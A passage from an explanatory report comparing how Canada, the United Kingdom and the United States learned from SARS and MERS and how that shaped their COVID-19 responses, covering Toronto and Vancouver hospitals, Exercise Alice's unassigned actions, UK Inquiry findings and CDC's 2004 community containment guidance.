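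The Toronto patient, a man in his early forties, had been nursing his mother. She had stayed at the same hotel and had died at home two days earlier, and the coroner had attributed her death to a heart attack. Her son waited in a crowded emergency department at Scarborough Grace Hospital, with only curtains between him and the other patients. Staff gave him vaporised medicine there, which may have helped spread the virus through the air. About 21 hours passed before a doctor started to isolate him.

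British Columbia, Vancouver's province, had five confirmed infections and no deaths. One nurse caught SARS from a later patient. Ontario had 247 probable cases. The commission counted 44 deaths there, one more than WHO recorded for all of Canada. About 77% of Ontario's cases were health workers, or patients or visitors at health facilities.

Warnings from Asia were part of the reason. On 20 February the British Columbia Centre for Disease Control had emailed hospitals about severe flu-like illness in travellers from mainland China or Hong Kong and in their close contacts, and repeated the alert twice before the end of the month. Doctors in the Vancouver emergency department had read it and were watching for such cases.

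Hospital staff wrongly suspected bird flu, but their precautions did not depend on the diagnosis. They treated every unexplained respiratory illness as airborne and relaxed the precautions once they knew more. The intensive care unit had used N95 respirators, which filter out fine airborne particles, since about 2001 because too many staff had been exposed to tuberculosis. The emergency department had switched to them five or six months before SARS. A recent audit had also criticised the department for leaving an influenza patient in the waiting room.

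Toronto's public health department also sent an alert to infectious disease and emergency doctors on 20 February, and the province alerted local health units the next day. But according to *SARS in Canada*, a chapter of the federal inquiry's report, the doctor who treated the man at Scarborough Grace had received nothing about the disease in Guangdong. He isolated his patient because he suspected tuberculosis. Ontario's alerts came from several senders, and nobody was clearly responsible for making sure they reached the wards.

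Vancouver was also lucky. Its patient had an obvious travel history and little time to infect anyone before he reached hospital. The only other person in his home was his wife, who had travelled with him. The Toronto man had not travelled and had caught the virus from his mother at home. When the Vancouver patient's heart or breathing suddenly failed during the night, a junior doctor and a respiratory therapist worked on him for about a minute without wearing respirators, but neither caught the virus.

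Skowronski, Petric and colleagues (2006), in *Coordinated Response to SARS, Vancouver, Canada*, accept that chance may have helped but argue that it does not fully explain the outcome. They are probably right, since the quick isolation followed from decisions that officials and hospital staff had made earlier. An alert might have helped in Toronto too. British Columbia's alert mentioned travellers' close contacts, so a Toronto doctor who had read it would have had a reason to ask the man about his mother's trip.

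The Vancouver patient appears to have arrived on 7 March, five days before WHO's global alert. Campbell's commission, which drew on the hospital's own chronology, gives that date, as do Skowronski and colleagues. *SARS in Canada* gives 13 March, the day after the alert, which would make the hospital's caution less impressive.

### Vancouver's vicarious learning

Vancouver is one of the clearest cases of a place that learned from a disaster elsewhere. British Columbia set up a pandemic influenza committee in 1999 with Hong Kong's 1997 human cases of bird flu in mind. Its plan was ready in February 2003, when Ontario had none and the federal plan was still a draft. In April, a British Columbia expert advising Ontario suggested using Ontario's pandemic plan, was shocked to learn that it did not exist, and had British Columbia's emailed over.

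Officials in British Columbia had a strong reason to see Hong Kong's problem as their own. About 2,000 passengers a day landed in Vancouver on direct flights from Hong Kong and mainland China. Toronto received 500, so its risk was lower but still considerable. Some of Vancouver's health workers also had personal ties to the region. Tom Lee, medical director of the emergency department at a Vancouver hospital, had read about the outbreak in a Chinese newspaper while visiting Hong Kong at Christmas.

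Toronto's hospitals did not learn quickly, even though they suffered the disaster directly. Putting a breathing tube into a SARS patient is especially dangerous for staff, and four health workers caught the disease during this procedure at Scarborough Grace on 17 March. Three more caught it the same way at another Toronto hospital a week later, as did six on 13 April. Two others caught it during a resuscitation on 28 May. Ontario's labour ministry, which was responsible for workplace safety, could offer little help. It had cut its medical staff from 19 doctors in 1992 to three and a half posts in 1996, and its officials had trouble even getting copies of the health ministry's instructions to hospitals. In British Columbia, the workplace safety board issued detailed guidelines early in the outbreak and inspected hospitals for compliance.

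### The Naylor and Campbell recommendations

The federal government asked the National Advisory Committee on SARS and Public Health, led by David Naylor, dean of medicine at the University of Toronto, to draw lessons for the whole country. *Learning from SARS* (2003), the committee's report, called for a national public health agency under a chief public health officer, more federal money for provincial and local public health, and better sharing of disease data between governments. The government announced the Public Health Agency of Canada in September 2004, only 14 months after the outbreak ended.

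Campbell's final report followed in early 2007 and dealt largely with Ontario's failure to protect its health workers. Its central recommendation was the precautionary principle, under which reasonable steps to reduce a risk should not wait for scientific certainty. A hospital following this principle would, as Vancouver General had done, start with respirators when nobody yet knows how a new disease spreads and change to surgical masks only when the evidence allows it.

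### What had decayed by 2020

Canada still had the agency in 2020, along with a plan that set out what each level of government should do. The federal government activated the plan on 15 January, before the country's first case. But the Auditor General of Canada's *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (2021) concluded that the agency was not adequately prepared and had underestimated the virus.

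Part of the problem was Canada's early-warning system, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, whose analysts and software have scanned the world's news for outbreaks since 1997. It had received a Chinese report of a flu outbreak on 27 November 2002, at the start of the SARS epidemic, but nobody translated the full text. From 2015 to 2018, the network sent between 21 and 61 alerts a year. In 2018 the agency started requiring senior managers to approve each alert, and the number fell to one in 2019 and one in 2020, neither of them about COVID-19.

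Agency officials replied that an alert was unnecessary because other international sources had already reported the outbreak by the end of December. They have a point, since Canada noticed the outbreak about as early as Taiwan and Singapore did. The network included the news from Wuhan in its daily report to Canadian officials on 31 December, and the chief public health officer emailed her provincial counterparts on 2 January. The missing alert mattered more to the network's 520 foreign subscribers, who did not receive the daily reports.

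The greater failure was in judging the danger. The agency produced five risk assessments between January and mid-March, and the first four rated the impact of the virus as low. The assessments used a trial method that described the risk at a given moment and was not designed to estimate whether the disease might become a pandemic. The agency's own guidance called for a forward-looking assessment, but the agency never made one. It raised the rating to high on 16 March, when Canada had 401 confirmed cases.

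Other weaknesses were older than SARS. In 1999, 2002 and 2008, the Auditor General called for common standards for sharing disease data between the provinces and the federal government. An agreement was in force across the country by 2016, but the parts that specified what to share were still unfinished in 2020. Provinces were supposed to report each COVID-19 case within 24 hours, but from February to June they did so for 4% of cases. Canada had little capacity to lose here, because it had never finished building the system that the SARS inquiry had asked for.

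When COVID-19 arrived, Canada's federal stockpile of medical equipment had been in poor shape for at least ten years. Internal audits in 2010 and 2013 found faults that managers promised to correct. Yet according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Securing Personal Protective Equipment and Medical Devices*, the Public Health Agency of Canada still had no rationale for how much it stored, and it bought what its budget allowed. Some of the stock had expired, and the agency did not track the age of other items. It then had to compete for supplies during a global shortage, and by the end of 2020 the federal government had spent more than C$7 billion on protective equipment and medical devices.

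Federal officials did not follow the precautionary principle either. In early 2020, federal guidance advised hospital staff to wear surgical masks for most care of COVID-19 patients and to keep N95 respirators for procedures likely to release fine particles into the air. The federal public health agency did not add airborne particles to its public account of how the virus spreads until November. The shortage of respirators may have influenced this advice, but a well-kept stockpile would have made it easier for officials to follow Campbell's recommendation.

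### Five years and seventeen

COVID-19 reached South Korea less than five years after the country's MERS outbreak, and Canada almost seventeen years after SARS. Many of the Korean officials who had struggled with testing in 2015 were probably still at work in 2020, and the public remembered the outbreak well. In Canada, budgets, managers and priorities had changed several times. The 2009 influenza pandemic also came after SARS, and much of the planning that the Auditor General examined dates from after that pandemic and concerns influenza.

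Neither time nor the death toll can be the whole explanation. Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore had the same seventeen years to forget SARS, and SARS killed more people in Canada than MERS did in South Korea, even relative to population.

One difference is that SARS was a local disaster in Canada. Almost all the cases were in Ontario, so most of the provinces that had to share data and maintain supplies had not experienced the outbreak directly. Health care is also a provincial responsibility, so the federal agency could not simply order action, as a government in Taipei or Singapore could.

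The places that stayed prepared also kept using what they had built. Taiwan did so in its vaccination campaigns, Singapore through its reserve clinics, and South Korea through emergency approval. Canada completed its joint federal and provincial response plan in 2017 and scheduled a large influenza pandemic exercise for 2020 to test it, but COVID-19 arrived before the exercise could take place.

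## The United Kingdom: lessons recorded and not acted on

The UK never had a SARS outbreak, but its officials had plenty of material on other countries' outbreaks. Between 2003 and 2018 they ran a long series of exercises, one of them prompted directly by South Korea's experience of MERS. In 2020 the country still could not test, trace and isolate people on a large scale. Officials had asked good questions about the foreign outbreaks, but the actions they agreed on were mostly to write more documents, and often nobody was responsible for completing those actions.

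### From SARS to the 2011 influenza strategy

Officials held the first of these exercises, Shipshape, in June 2003, before the SARS outbreak had ended. The Health Protection Agency then published its own lessons, including weaknesses in its contact database and surge capacity. The agency was the obvious body to correct these weaknesses, but the government abolished it in 2013 and passed its work to a new body, Public Health England.

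By then the 2009 swine flu pandemic had reshaped British planning. It spread quickly but turned out to be mild. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, an account of the public inquiry's first report, reports that this gave the UK a false sense of security. The government's next pandemic plan, the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy, came out in 2011 and was still its only pandemic strategy when COVID-19 arrived.

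The strategy was a plan for mitigation, and it stated that stopping the spread of a pandemic influenza virus would not be possible. In the first weeks, health workers would look for cases, ask patients to isolate, and give antiviral drugs to them and some of their contacts. This would slow the virus a little and provide data on how dangerous it was. Once the virus was spreading widely, the health service would concentrate on treating the sick until a vaccine was ready.

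The plan also claimed to cover SARS. It said that planners could adapt it to other infectious diseases, such as an outbreak of SARS in health care settings. It acknowledged that such a disease would spread in a very different pattern, but did not explain how to adapt the plan. The change would have been large, since it meant switching from mitigation to containment.

Officials planned separately for new diseases, but only for small outbreaks. The National Risk Register, the public version of the government's risk assessment, estimated in 2017 that an influenza pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. For an emerging infectious disease, the category that included SARS and MERS, it gave an estimate of several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. British planning therefore covered a huge influenza epidemic that nobody would try to stop and a small outbreak of a new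 disease that specialists could stop by themselves, but not a huge epidemic of a new disease that a government might want to stop.

### Eight beds for dangerous airborne diseases

The small scenario also determined what the health service built. In the mid-2010s officials set up a programme for "high consequence infectious diseases", meaning rare and dangerous infections such as Ebola and MERS. They aimed to agree how hospitals would handle a patient with one of these infections at every stage, and they provided eight specialist beds for those that spread through the air.

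Eight beds were a reasonable number for the cases the UK had seen, which were single travellers. In August 2018 one arrived with MERS, and Public Health England dealt with the case successfully. But eight beds would have been of little use in an outbreak like South Korea's, which had 186 patients. Taiwan, with about a third of the UK's population, had expanded to 1,100 beds in negative-pressure rooms after SARS. British hospitals had other isolation rooms, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but Taiwan's planners were clearly preparing for a much larger outbreak.

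### Exercise Alice, February 2016

When MERS spread through South Korean hospitals in 2015, Public Health England activated a national coordination centre, mainly to ensure the health service could handle imported cases. According to *Mers CoV*, Public Health England's internal review, the response was so short that staff did not hold a formal debrief and later identified the main issues from the records.

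On 22 January 2016 Sally Davies, England's Chief Medical Officer, wrote to invite officials to a one-day exercise on how the health system would respond to MERS patients in England. She had commissioned the exercise because of the Korean outbreak.

Some officials already had a Korean account of the MERS outbreak before the exercise. On 27 January Andrew Riley, a public health official in the Welsh government, emailed colleagues about the exercise and attached a Korean report from November 2015. He wrote that MERS could be very infectious in certain circumstances and cited the 186 confirmed patients in 16 hospitals. David Goulding, one of the recipients, attended the exercise less than three weeks later.

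Exercise Alice took place in Westminster on 15 February. Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016) lists 32 participants from the Department of Health, NHS England and Public Health England. One of them, Chris Whitty, was Chief Medical Officer when COVID-19 arrived.

In the scenario, 60 people from London and the Birmingham area returned from a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia, all apparently well. Ten days later, three of them went to three different hospitals with flu-like symptoms. The emergency departments were already full of patients with similar symptoms. Doctors suspected MERS once they saw the patients' travel history, and laboratories confirmed two of the cases after two days. By then, two of the patients had been to a large gathering at a London mosque. The outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

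The scenario resembled the Korean outbreak in many ways, but it had only 13 contacts for each case, which made contact tracing look much easier. South Korea had quarantined about 90 people per case, and the Health Protection Agency's own rule of thumb, taken from Toronto, was up to 100. At 100 per case, 50 cases could have meant 5,000 people in quarantine.

The participants asked for more details about the roughly 17,000 people South Korea had quarantined, including whether any had passed on the virus, and asked how the country had screened departing travellers. They also discussed its use of hotels for quarantine, and whether British airports should check arrivals for fever. They suggested looking at Canada's experience of SARS and at the recent Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Their questions were sensible, and officials in Seoul could have answered many of them.

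Quarantine was the most controversial subject. Participants used "quarantine" and "self-isolation" interchangeably, although most took quarantine to be compulsory and self-isolation voluntary. Some thought compulsion impractical and legally doubtful. The group could not agree on what to do with contacts who felt well but were at high risk, or whether to treat them as infected. Participants recognised that people isolating at home would need some social care. The group left the disagreements unresolved and asked for a plan setting out the options.

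They also found gaps in testing. An NHS participant said there was "no systematic way of doing the sampling" outside hospitals. Nobody could identify which professional was qualified to decide whether a contact without symptoms could stay at home. The group suggested a live online database of contacts, which would have addressed a weakness the Health Protection Agency had found in its own system after SARS.

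### What became of the twelve actions

The exercise produced 12 actions, but the "Action allocation" column in the appendix listing them is blank. The report ends with a disclaimer that the lessons were not necessarily Public Health England's official position, and a suggestion that "the appropriate organisations" review them and decide whether to do anything more. Of the 32 participants, 21 returned feedback forms, and all 21 agreed that the exercise had achieved its aim.

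Six years later, somebody asked what had come of each action. The UK Health Security Agency, which had taken over Public Health England's infectious disease work in October 2021, replied to the request. The table summarises its answers, from *Freedom of Information requests* (2022).

| Action from Exercise Alice | The agency's account in 2022 |
|---|---|
| 1. Instructional video on protective equipment | Outside Public Health England's remit |
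| 2. Protocol for starting clinical trials quickly | Outside its remit |
| 3. Guidelines for sharing out scarce treatments | Outside its remit |
| 4. Procedure for MERS antibody tests, with a plan to scale it up | Staff developed the procedure and used it for the imported case in 2018; laboratories had practised scaling up in other outbreaks |
| 5. Briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak | Names no paper; port screening is of minimal use, and details of individual cases are unavailable apart from the first patient |
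| 6. Summary of lessons from Ebola | General lessons went into the agency's incident procedures |
| 7. Options plan for quarantine and self-isolation | Background research went into guidance; enforcement was outside its remit |
| 8. Plan for taking samples in the community | Guidance is available; officials would set the scale and find the resources during an incident |
| 9. Live tool for collecting data from contacts | Several existing systems, with the choice depending on the size of the outbreak |
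| 10. Definition of a high-risk contact | Included in guidance |
| 11. Answers to contacts' common questions | Available online |
| 12. Paper on ways to communicate with NHS staff | Outside its remit |

Four of the actions were therefore entirely outside the remit of the organisation that recorded them. They may have belonged to the Department of Health or the NHS, both of which had sent people to the exercise. Because the allocation column was blank, each organisation could assume that another was dealing with them.

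The agency's answer on South Korea is the weakest. Nothing in it suggests that anyone wrote the briefing paper. The claim that only the first patient's details were available is wrong, since by 2022 researchers had published a detailed account of the hospital outbreaks in Daejeon. Even without details of individual patients, a useful paper could have explained South Korea's testing bottleneck and the emergency approval of test kits that the country was already preparing.

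In the agency's defence, MERS posed a very low risk to people in the UK, and several of the other actions did lead to guidance. Its staff also point to the successful handling of the 2018 case. But a single case could only test whether doctors can recognise a disease and isolate a patient, not whether the country can trace thousands of contacts, the problem that had overwhelmed South Korea in 2015.

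Completing all 12 actions would not have solved that problem either. The participants had seen that the UK lacked capacity, but they asked for a video, guidelines, procedures, papers and plans describing how it might respond. None of the actions was to add contact tracers or to have laboratories outside the public system test for the virus. The plan for scaling up testing covered antibody tests, which mostly show past infection and are poor at detecting early infection.

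Very few people could check progress because the exercise was secret. Public Health England at first refused to release details, citing national security, according to City AM's *Government ran secret coronavirus outbreak exercise five years ago*. Moosa Qureshi, a hospital consultant, obtained the details through a freedom of information request well after COVID-19 arrived.

### Exercise Cygnus, October 2016

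Exercise Cygnus, eight months after Alice, was much larger and dealt with influenza. It began in the seventh week of an imagined severe pandemic, long after the time for containment, so it gave officials no practice in testing and tracing. Its report concluded that the UK's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. This time the government planned to fix the problems by 2018, but by June 2020 officials had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations.

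One reason the UK did not act on these lessons was that the government had moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. Ministers in that government say this work made the UK better at stockpiling medicines and distributing vaccines. Another reason was that emergency planning was spread across many bodies. The public inquiry's diagram shows more than 60 of them, and the BBC points out that no single one was ultimately accountable. Taiwan and Hong Kong had dealt with this weakness after SARS by giving one central body clear authority.

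### January to March 2020

Public Health England had a reliable test in January 2020, about as early as South Korea did. Officials announced the country's first two cases on 31 January, and both patients went to a specialist unit in Newcastle. For a few weeks the response followed the plan for a small outbreak of an exotic disease, with specialist beds and a team that traced each patient's contacts.

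That team was very small for the task. On 18 February the government's scientific advisers recorded that Public Health England could cope with five new cases a week, which meant isolating 800 contacts. They thought it might manage 50 cases a week and 8,000 contacts. The scenario in Exercise Alice also had 50 cases, but with 650 contacts.

On 12 March the government stopped testing people with symptoms in the community, told them to stay at home for seven days, and reserved tests mainly for hospital patients. By then the UK had 590 confirmed cases and had tested fewer than 30,000 people, about as many as South Korea could test in a day and a half. A week later the authorities removed COVID-19 from their list of high consequence infectious diseases.

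The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published on 19 November 2026, covers the decision to halt community testing. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a news summary of the report's findings, attributes the halt to a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity. Halting the tests left ministers with little information about how fast the virus was spreading, just when they had to decide how strictly to restrict daily life.

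Duncan Selbie, the chief executive of Public Health England, told the Inquiry that he had never planned for mass testing or pressed the government to provide it. Yet at one of the early televised briefings, Jenny Harries, England's deputy chief medical officer, called the UK an "international exemplar" in preparedness.

Hallett's *Module 2 report* (2025), on political decisions during the pandemic, calls February 2020 "a lost month". Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the Inquiry, found that all four UK governments had relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was ready. They then failed to act when it became clear that testing and tracing were inadequate, which made a national lockdown more likely. She cites evidence that locking down a week before 23 March would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. That estimate depends on a model of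 how people would have behaved, so it is less certain than it looks. It also covers only the timing of the lockdown, not how many lives a working test, trace and isolate system would have saved.

Jeremy Hunt, who was health secretary from 2012 to 2018, went further and told the Inquiry that the UK might have avoided its first lockdown if it had learned from abroad. This is plausible, because South Korea never had a national lockdown. But the UK had a harder task by March. A genetic analysis by Louis du Plessis and colleagues, published in 2021, identified more than 1,000 separate chains of infection started by travellers arriving mostly from Spain, France and Italy. Even with South Korea's testing capacity, the UK would have struggled to contain that many unless it had also restricted travel or started much earlier. An East Asian system might have delayed or shortened the lockdown, but it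 is less clear that it could have prevented it.

Building the missing capacity during the pandemic was slow and expensive. The government set a target of 100,000 tests a day only in April and launched its tracing service in England at the end of May. It gave the service a budget of £37 billion over two years. Even so, people the service asked to isolate received too little money and practical help, according to Hits Radio's report on the Module 7 findings. Participants in Exercise Alice had recognised in 2016 that people isolating at home would need such support.

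Bereaved families in Wales believe the Inquiry has been too gentle. *Covid group receive "most disappointing report to date"* (McNicholls Vale, 2026) quotes their complaint that the Module 7 report gives a chronology but little analysis of Welsh decisions. Routine testing of people without symptoms did not start in Welsh care homes until 16 May 2020, later than in the rest of the UK. The Welsh government has blamed the delay on a shortage of scientific evidence. The families say the report does not support that explanation and points to a lack of resources and preparedness. They are angry that the Inquiry did not pursue this further.

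### What the Inquiry says about East Asia

Hallett's Module 1 report found that the UK had failed to learn from the preparations that Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore made after SARS and MERS. Adam Kucharski, an epidemiologist who advised several governments during the pandemic, agreed in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Expert comment first report UK Covid-19 Inquiry published*. He stressed the value of training and paying public health teams before a pandemic starts. He also credited the digital systems in Taiwan and South Korea that linked travel records, contacts and cases with reducing the need for restrictions on everyone.

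Kucharski includes Japan among the places better prepared because of SARS and MERS, although Japan had no outbreak of either. Evidently, a country could respond better without having had an outbreak of its own.

During the Module 7 hearings in 2025, the Inquiry also heard that the government had missed numerous opportunities to learn from the systems in South Korea and Germany, according to *Covid-19 Inquiry*, a summary by Garden Court North, a barristers' chambers that took part. Germany had no deaths from SARS or MERS on the scale of the Asian outbreaks, which suggests that a country can build a useful system without suffering such an outbreak first. In early 2020, British officials could have copied this European neighbour, which had no more experience of such outbreaks than the UK.

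### "Prepared for flu, not COVID"

The best-known conclusion of the Module 1 report is that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Thomas House, an epidemic modeller at the University of Manchester, and others object that "prepared for flu, not COVID" misdescribes the failure. If they are right, replacing an influenza plan with a coronavirus plan would not have helped much.

Much evidence supports the objection. The worst case in the 2011 strategy, with half the population ill and 2.5% of those people dying, would have killed about one person in 80. COVID-19 has killed over 230,000 people in the UK, or about one in 290, although lockdowns and vaccines kept that number down. A country ready for that influenza scenario would have had large stocks of protective equipment, a plan for care homes and some idea of how to keep schools and hospitals running. Exercise Cygnus had shown that the UK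 was not ready for severe influenza either.

COVID-19 also spreads more like influenza than like SARS in that people often pass it on without symptoms. A British plan based on the SARS outbreak would probably have relied on recognising sick people, as Singapore's procedures did at first.

The UK also remembered the threat from coronaviruses. Exercise Alice was about one, and its participants identified most of the practical problems that the country faced four years later. Even without a better guess about the next virus, they could see that the UK could not take samples in the community. The government needed to give someone the job and the money to fix this.

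But the focus on influenza did affect what the UK built. People with influenza become infectious quickly and pass on the virus within about three days, so contact tracers have little chance of keeping up. Doctors can also prescribe antiviral drugs based on symptoms, and in 2009 England handed them out through a website and telephone line without testing most patients. A planner who expects influenza therefore has little reason to pay for mass testing or thousands of tracers. COVID-19 at first took around five days to pass from one person to the next, which gave tracers more time, and there was no drug to give people while they waited for a vaccine.

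So the objection is right about equipment, care homes and unfinished recommendations, which would have mattered in any severe pandemic. It is less convincing about testing and tracing, because a system for these seemed unnecessary to planners who assumed that nobody could stop the virus. Hallett says that the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic, but she also faults the 2011 strategy for giving too little thought to preventing a pandemic's spread, and says that groupthink undermined the advice ministers received. Her first report also recommends a single strategy for all kinds of civil emergency, which suggests that she saw problems beyond the choice of virus.

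### Reforms since 2024

Several of the ten recommendations in the Module 1 report address the faults visible in Exercise Alice. Hallett called for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. She recommended that governments publish the findings within three months and, within six, an action plan that specifies who will do what. She also wanted a committee of senior ministers in each government to take responsibility for preparedness. These rules would have barred officials from keeping Alice secret for five years or leaving its allocation column blank.

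The UK government responded in January 2025. That autumn it ran Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. In November 2025 the Cabinet Office started an online dashboard to track the Inquiry's recommendations, and its page, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), was last updated on 27 November 2026. In its reply to the Module 2 report, the government promised to use the dashboard to record its progress on that report's 19 recommendations too. Replies to the Inquiry's reports on health care and on vaccines and treatments followed in September and October 2026.

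This is an improvement on 2016, when an outsider needed a freedom of information request to learn that the actions existed. But most of these reforms concern how the government makes and tracks its plans. In November 2026, 23 years after SARS, the Inquiry was still recommending that the UK set up a nationwide test, trace and isolate system. The Module 7 report made nine recommendations, which also included reliable financial support for people in isolation, border measures and better data. Hallett expects governments to carry out all nine before the Inquiry closes. Its last three reports are due in the first half of 2027.

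The proposal for one UK-wide system has already raised the question of who would run it. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have separate governments responsible for health, and the Welsh families say that moving testing and tracing to the UK level would have huge significance for them. The Association of Directors of Public Health, whose members lead public health work in local areas, welcomes a single system but wants a clearly defined local role in it from the start, along with data down to postcode level and enough money to do the work (De Souza, 2026, *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*).

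The UK had a large testing capacity for a while, and Module 7 of the Covid-19 Inquiry examined how to preserve it. The government opened the Rosalind Franklin Laboratory in Leamington Spa in 2021 to process very large numbers of COVID-19 tests, and closed it less than two years later.

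## The United States: SARS guidance overtaken by influenza planning

The United States studied SARS at least as closely as the UK did. Within a year of the outbreak, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had written detailed guidance on isolating patients, quarantining their contacts and preparing laboratories. From 2005, however, most new money for epidemics went to influenza vaccines and drugs. When COVID-19 arrived, the country could not test enough people to find out where the virus was spreading. Neglect of the SARS guidance only partly explains this, because American testing in early 2020 followed much the same design that CDC had used for SARS.

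### Eight confirmed infections and no deaths

WHO's final table gives the United States 27 probable SARS cases, of which only eight had laboratory confirmation, according to HealthDay's *Understanding SARS* (2004). CDC had deliberately looked for many more. *SARS Surveillance during Emergency Public Health Response, United States, March–July 2003* (Schrag, Brooks and colleagues, 2004) reports that health departments submitted 1,460 unexplained respiratory illnesses, of which 398 met the definition of a suspect or probable case. Blood tests ruled out SARS in 206 of these. Another 184 stayed unresolved because nobody had collected the later blood sample the test required. The only possible spread inside the country was between a husband and wife who had both stayed at a Hong Kong hotel where the virus was spreading.

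Officials offered several reasons for this escape. CDC's director, Julie Gerberding, told a Senate committee that spending on preparedness after the anthrax letters had "really paid off", according to California Healthline's *U.S., World Health Officials Testify on SARS Outbreak*. CDC also told the Senate on 21 May that it had handed more than a million health alert cards to arriving air passengers.

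Gerberding also gave hospitals some of the credit. In *SARS in check in the U.S., but that could change*, an April 2003 article, she pointed out that American hospitals already used isolation rooms and N95 respirators for tuberculosis. But she warned that one highly infectious patient could still infect a very large number of people. She later admitted, according to the magazine *In These Times*, that CDC did not fully understand why SARS had not spread.

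CDC's own research soon cast doubt on the explanation about hospitals. Park, Peck and colleagues (2004), in *Lack of SARS Transmission among Healthcare Workers, United States*, traced 110 health workers who had been within three feet of a patient with confirmed SARS. Of the 102 with complete records, 45 had been that close at least once without any mask, and 72 without eye protection. Four of the eight hospitals and clinics in the study never started full precautions. Even among workers who met patients only after full precautions had begun, about half had some unprotected contact.

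None of the 103 workers who gave blood samples had caught the SARS virus. One of them had twice put a breathing tube into a patient before anyone diagnosed SARS, and that procedure infected many staff in Toronto. Park, Peck and colleagues suggest that the United States had few highly infectious patients and few risky procedures, and warn that its hospitals' usual practices might not be good enough in another outbreak. This is strong evidence that the country was lucky, and CDC researchers published it in February 2004, while SARS was still in the news.

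### The Institute of Medicine workshop

American officials also did not assume that SARS had gone for good. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm told senators in May 2003 that "the worst of SARS is yet to come", according to The Washington Times (2003). At the end of September, the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, held a two-day workshop on the outbreak. *Learning from SARS: Preparing for the Next Disease Outbreak* (2004) summarizes the participants' views but makes no formal recommendations.

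Participants agreed that old methods had stopped SARS, and that prompt surveillance and containment would work against almost any microbial threat. They said surveillance needed enough laboratories, trained staff and suitable laws, but need not be prohibitively expensive. They were less sure about quarantine. Some considered it the least effective measure because people without symptoms rarely, if ever, passed on SARS, but they thought it could help where doctors were slow to recognise the sick. It would work only if people trusted the authorities and did not lose their pay or their jobs.

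Workshop participants also anticipated how interest in SARS might fade. In one scenario, officials quickly contained a second outbreak in Asia, and people came to regard SARS as a nuisance and became less vigilant. Alan Shaw, of Merck's vaccine business, expected work on SARS vaccines and drugs to stop if the disease did not return for a few years.

One serious gap was that the workshop did not compare how different countries responded, and with what results. The summary lists this among the important subjects left out. Participants heard about Toronto, Singapore and Vietnam, but they did not systematically examine what the better-prepared places had that the United States lacked.

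Attention was already divided between SARS and influenza. Participants noted that influenza killed an average of 36,000 Americans a year, nearly 50 times as many people as SARS had killed worldwide. One speaker, the influenza researcher Robert Webster, wanted stockpiles of antiviral drugs, vaccines against pandemic strains and factories that could make vaccines quickly. That winter, just before the summary appeared, the avian influenza virus H5N1 killed 16 of the first 20 people known to have caught it in Vietnam and Thailand.

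### What CDC told communities to do

CDC published *Public Health Guidance for Community-Level Preparedness and Response* (2004) in draft in November 2003 and released a revised version on 8 January 2004. The guidance stated that the United States was clearly "susceptible to the types of outbreaks" seen in Hong Kong, Singapore, Taiwan and Toronto, so CDC did not dismiss SARS as a problem for other countries.

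The guidance told state and local health departments to find cases quickly, isolate them, and trace and monitor their contacts. CDC's *Interventions for Community Containment*, an appendix, arranged the possible measures by severity:

| Measure | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Contacts check themselves for symptoms twice a day | Low risk of infection |
| A health worker checks each contact every day | Moderate or high risk, with enough staff to watch closely |
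| Quarantine, generally for 10 days | High risk, and some danger of missing the first symptoms |
| Closing particular schools, offices or markets | Spread within a group, with unclear links between cases |
| A community-wide "snow day", with schools, offices and transport closed | Extensive spread, with many cases of unknown origin |
| Closing off a whole area | The same conditions, if milder measures fail |

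CDC had looked carefully at the countries SARS hit. Its *Lessons Learned* reports that quarantine did not have to be compulsory, since in most places more than 90% of people complied voluntarily. It also advises communities to plan for lost income, food deliveries and mental health care. British officials left these issues unresolved in Exercise Alice twelve years later.

The guidance asked health departments to identify "surge capacity" for testing and contact tracing in case of a large outbreak, but it did not say how much they would need. Officials had good reason to expect shortages. In *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, testimony for the audit office of Congress, Kanof (2003) had warned that a large outbreak could leave hospitals short of beds, staff and respirators.

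The guidance shared the main weakness of Singapore's plans. CDC's *Rationale and Goals* considered it unlikely that people without symptoms could spread SARS. That was a sound reading of the evidence, but it meant a community following the guidance exactly in January 2020 would have missed many COVID-19 infections.

### The turn to influenza in 2005

In a 2008 copy of CDC's website, the section on isolation and quarantine is still dated 3 May 2005. The agency later added a notice that nobody had reported a case of SARS since 2004, though some of the guidelines remained in use. Eventually it archived the pages and stopped maintaining them.

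Meanwhile, H5N1 had spread through poultry across Asia and into Europe, and killed about half of the people known to have caught it. On 1 November 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for US$7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic. The request included more than US$6 billion to develop and buy vaccines and antiviral drugs, US$644 million to prepare federal, state and local governments, and US$251 million to detect and contain outbreaks abroad. Congress approved most of the money by mid-2006.

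The choice was reasonable for influenza, for which drugs and vaccines already existed. But controlling SARS had required laboratories, isolation rooms and people to trace contacts. Trained contact tracers can work on almost any contagious disease, including those caused by coronaviruses, against which a stockpile of influenza drugs is useless.

Some of the SARS guidance reappeared in influenza planning. In 2007 CDC published a plan for slowing an influenza pandemic by closing schools, cancelling gatherings and asking the households of sick people to stay at home. These measures closely resembled the 2004 "snow days", and they shaped the lockdowns of 2020. The plan left out large-scale testing and tracing, the part of the SARS response that might have made some closures unnecessary.

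The United States did learn from SARS in vaccine research. Government scientists had studied coronavirus proteins for years and made a SARS vaccine, which they put into cold storage when the disease disappeared. According to KFF Health News' *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus … Until It Was Too Late*, they met on 10 January 2020 to discuss the new virus and started work on a vaccine five days later. This was vicarious learning, and it probably lasted because research institutes kept paying people to do the work.

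### Outbreaks that did little harm

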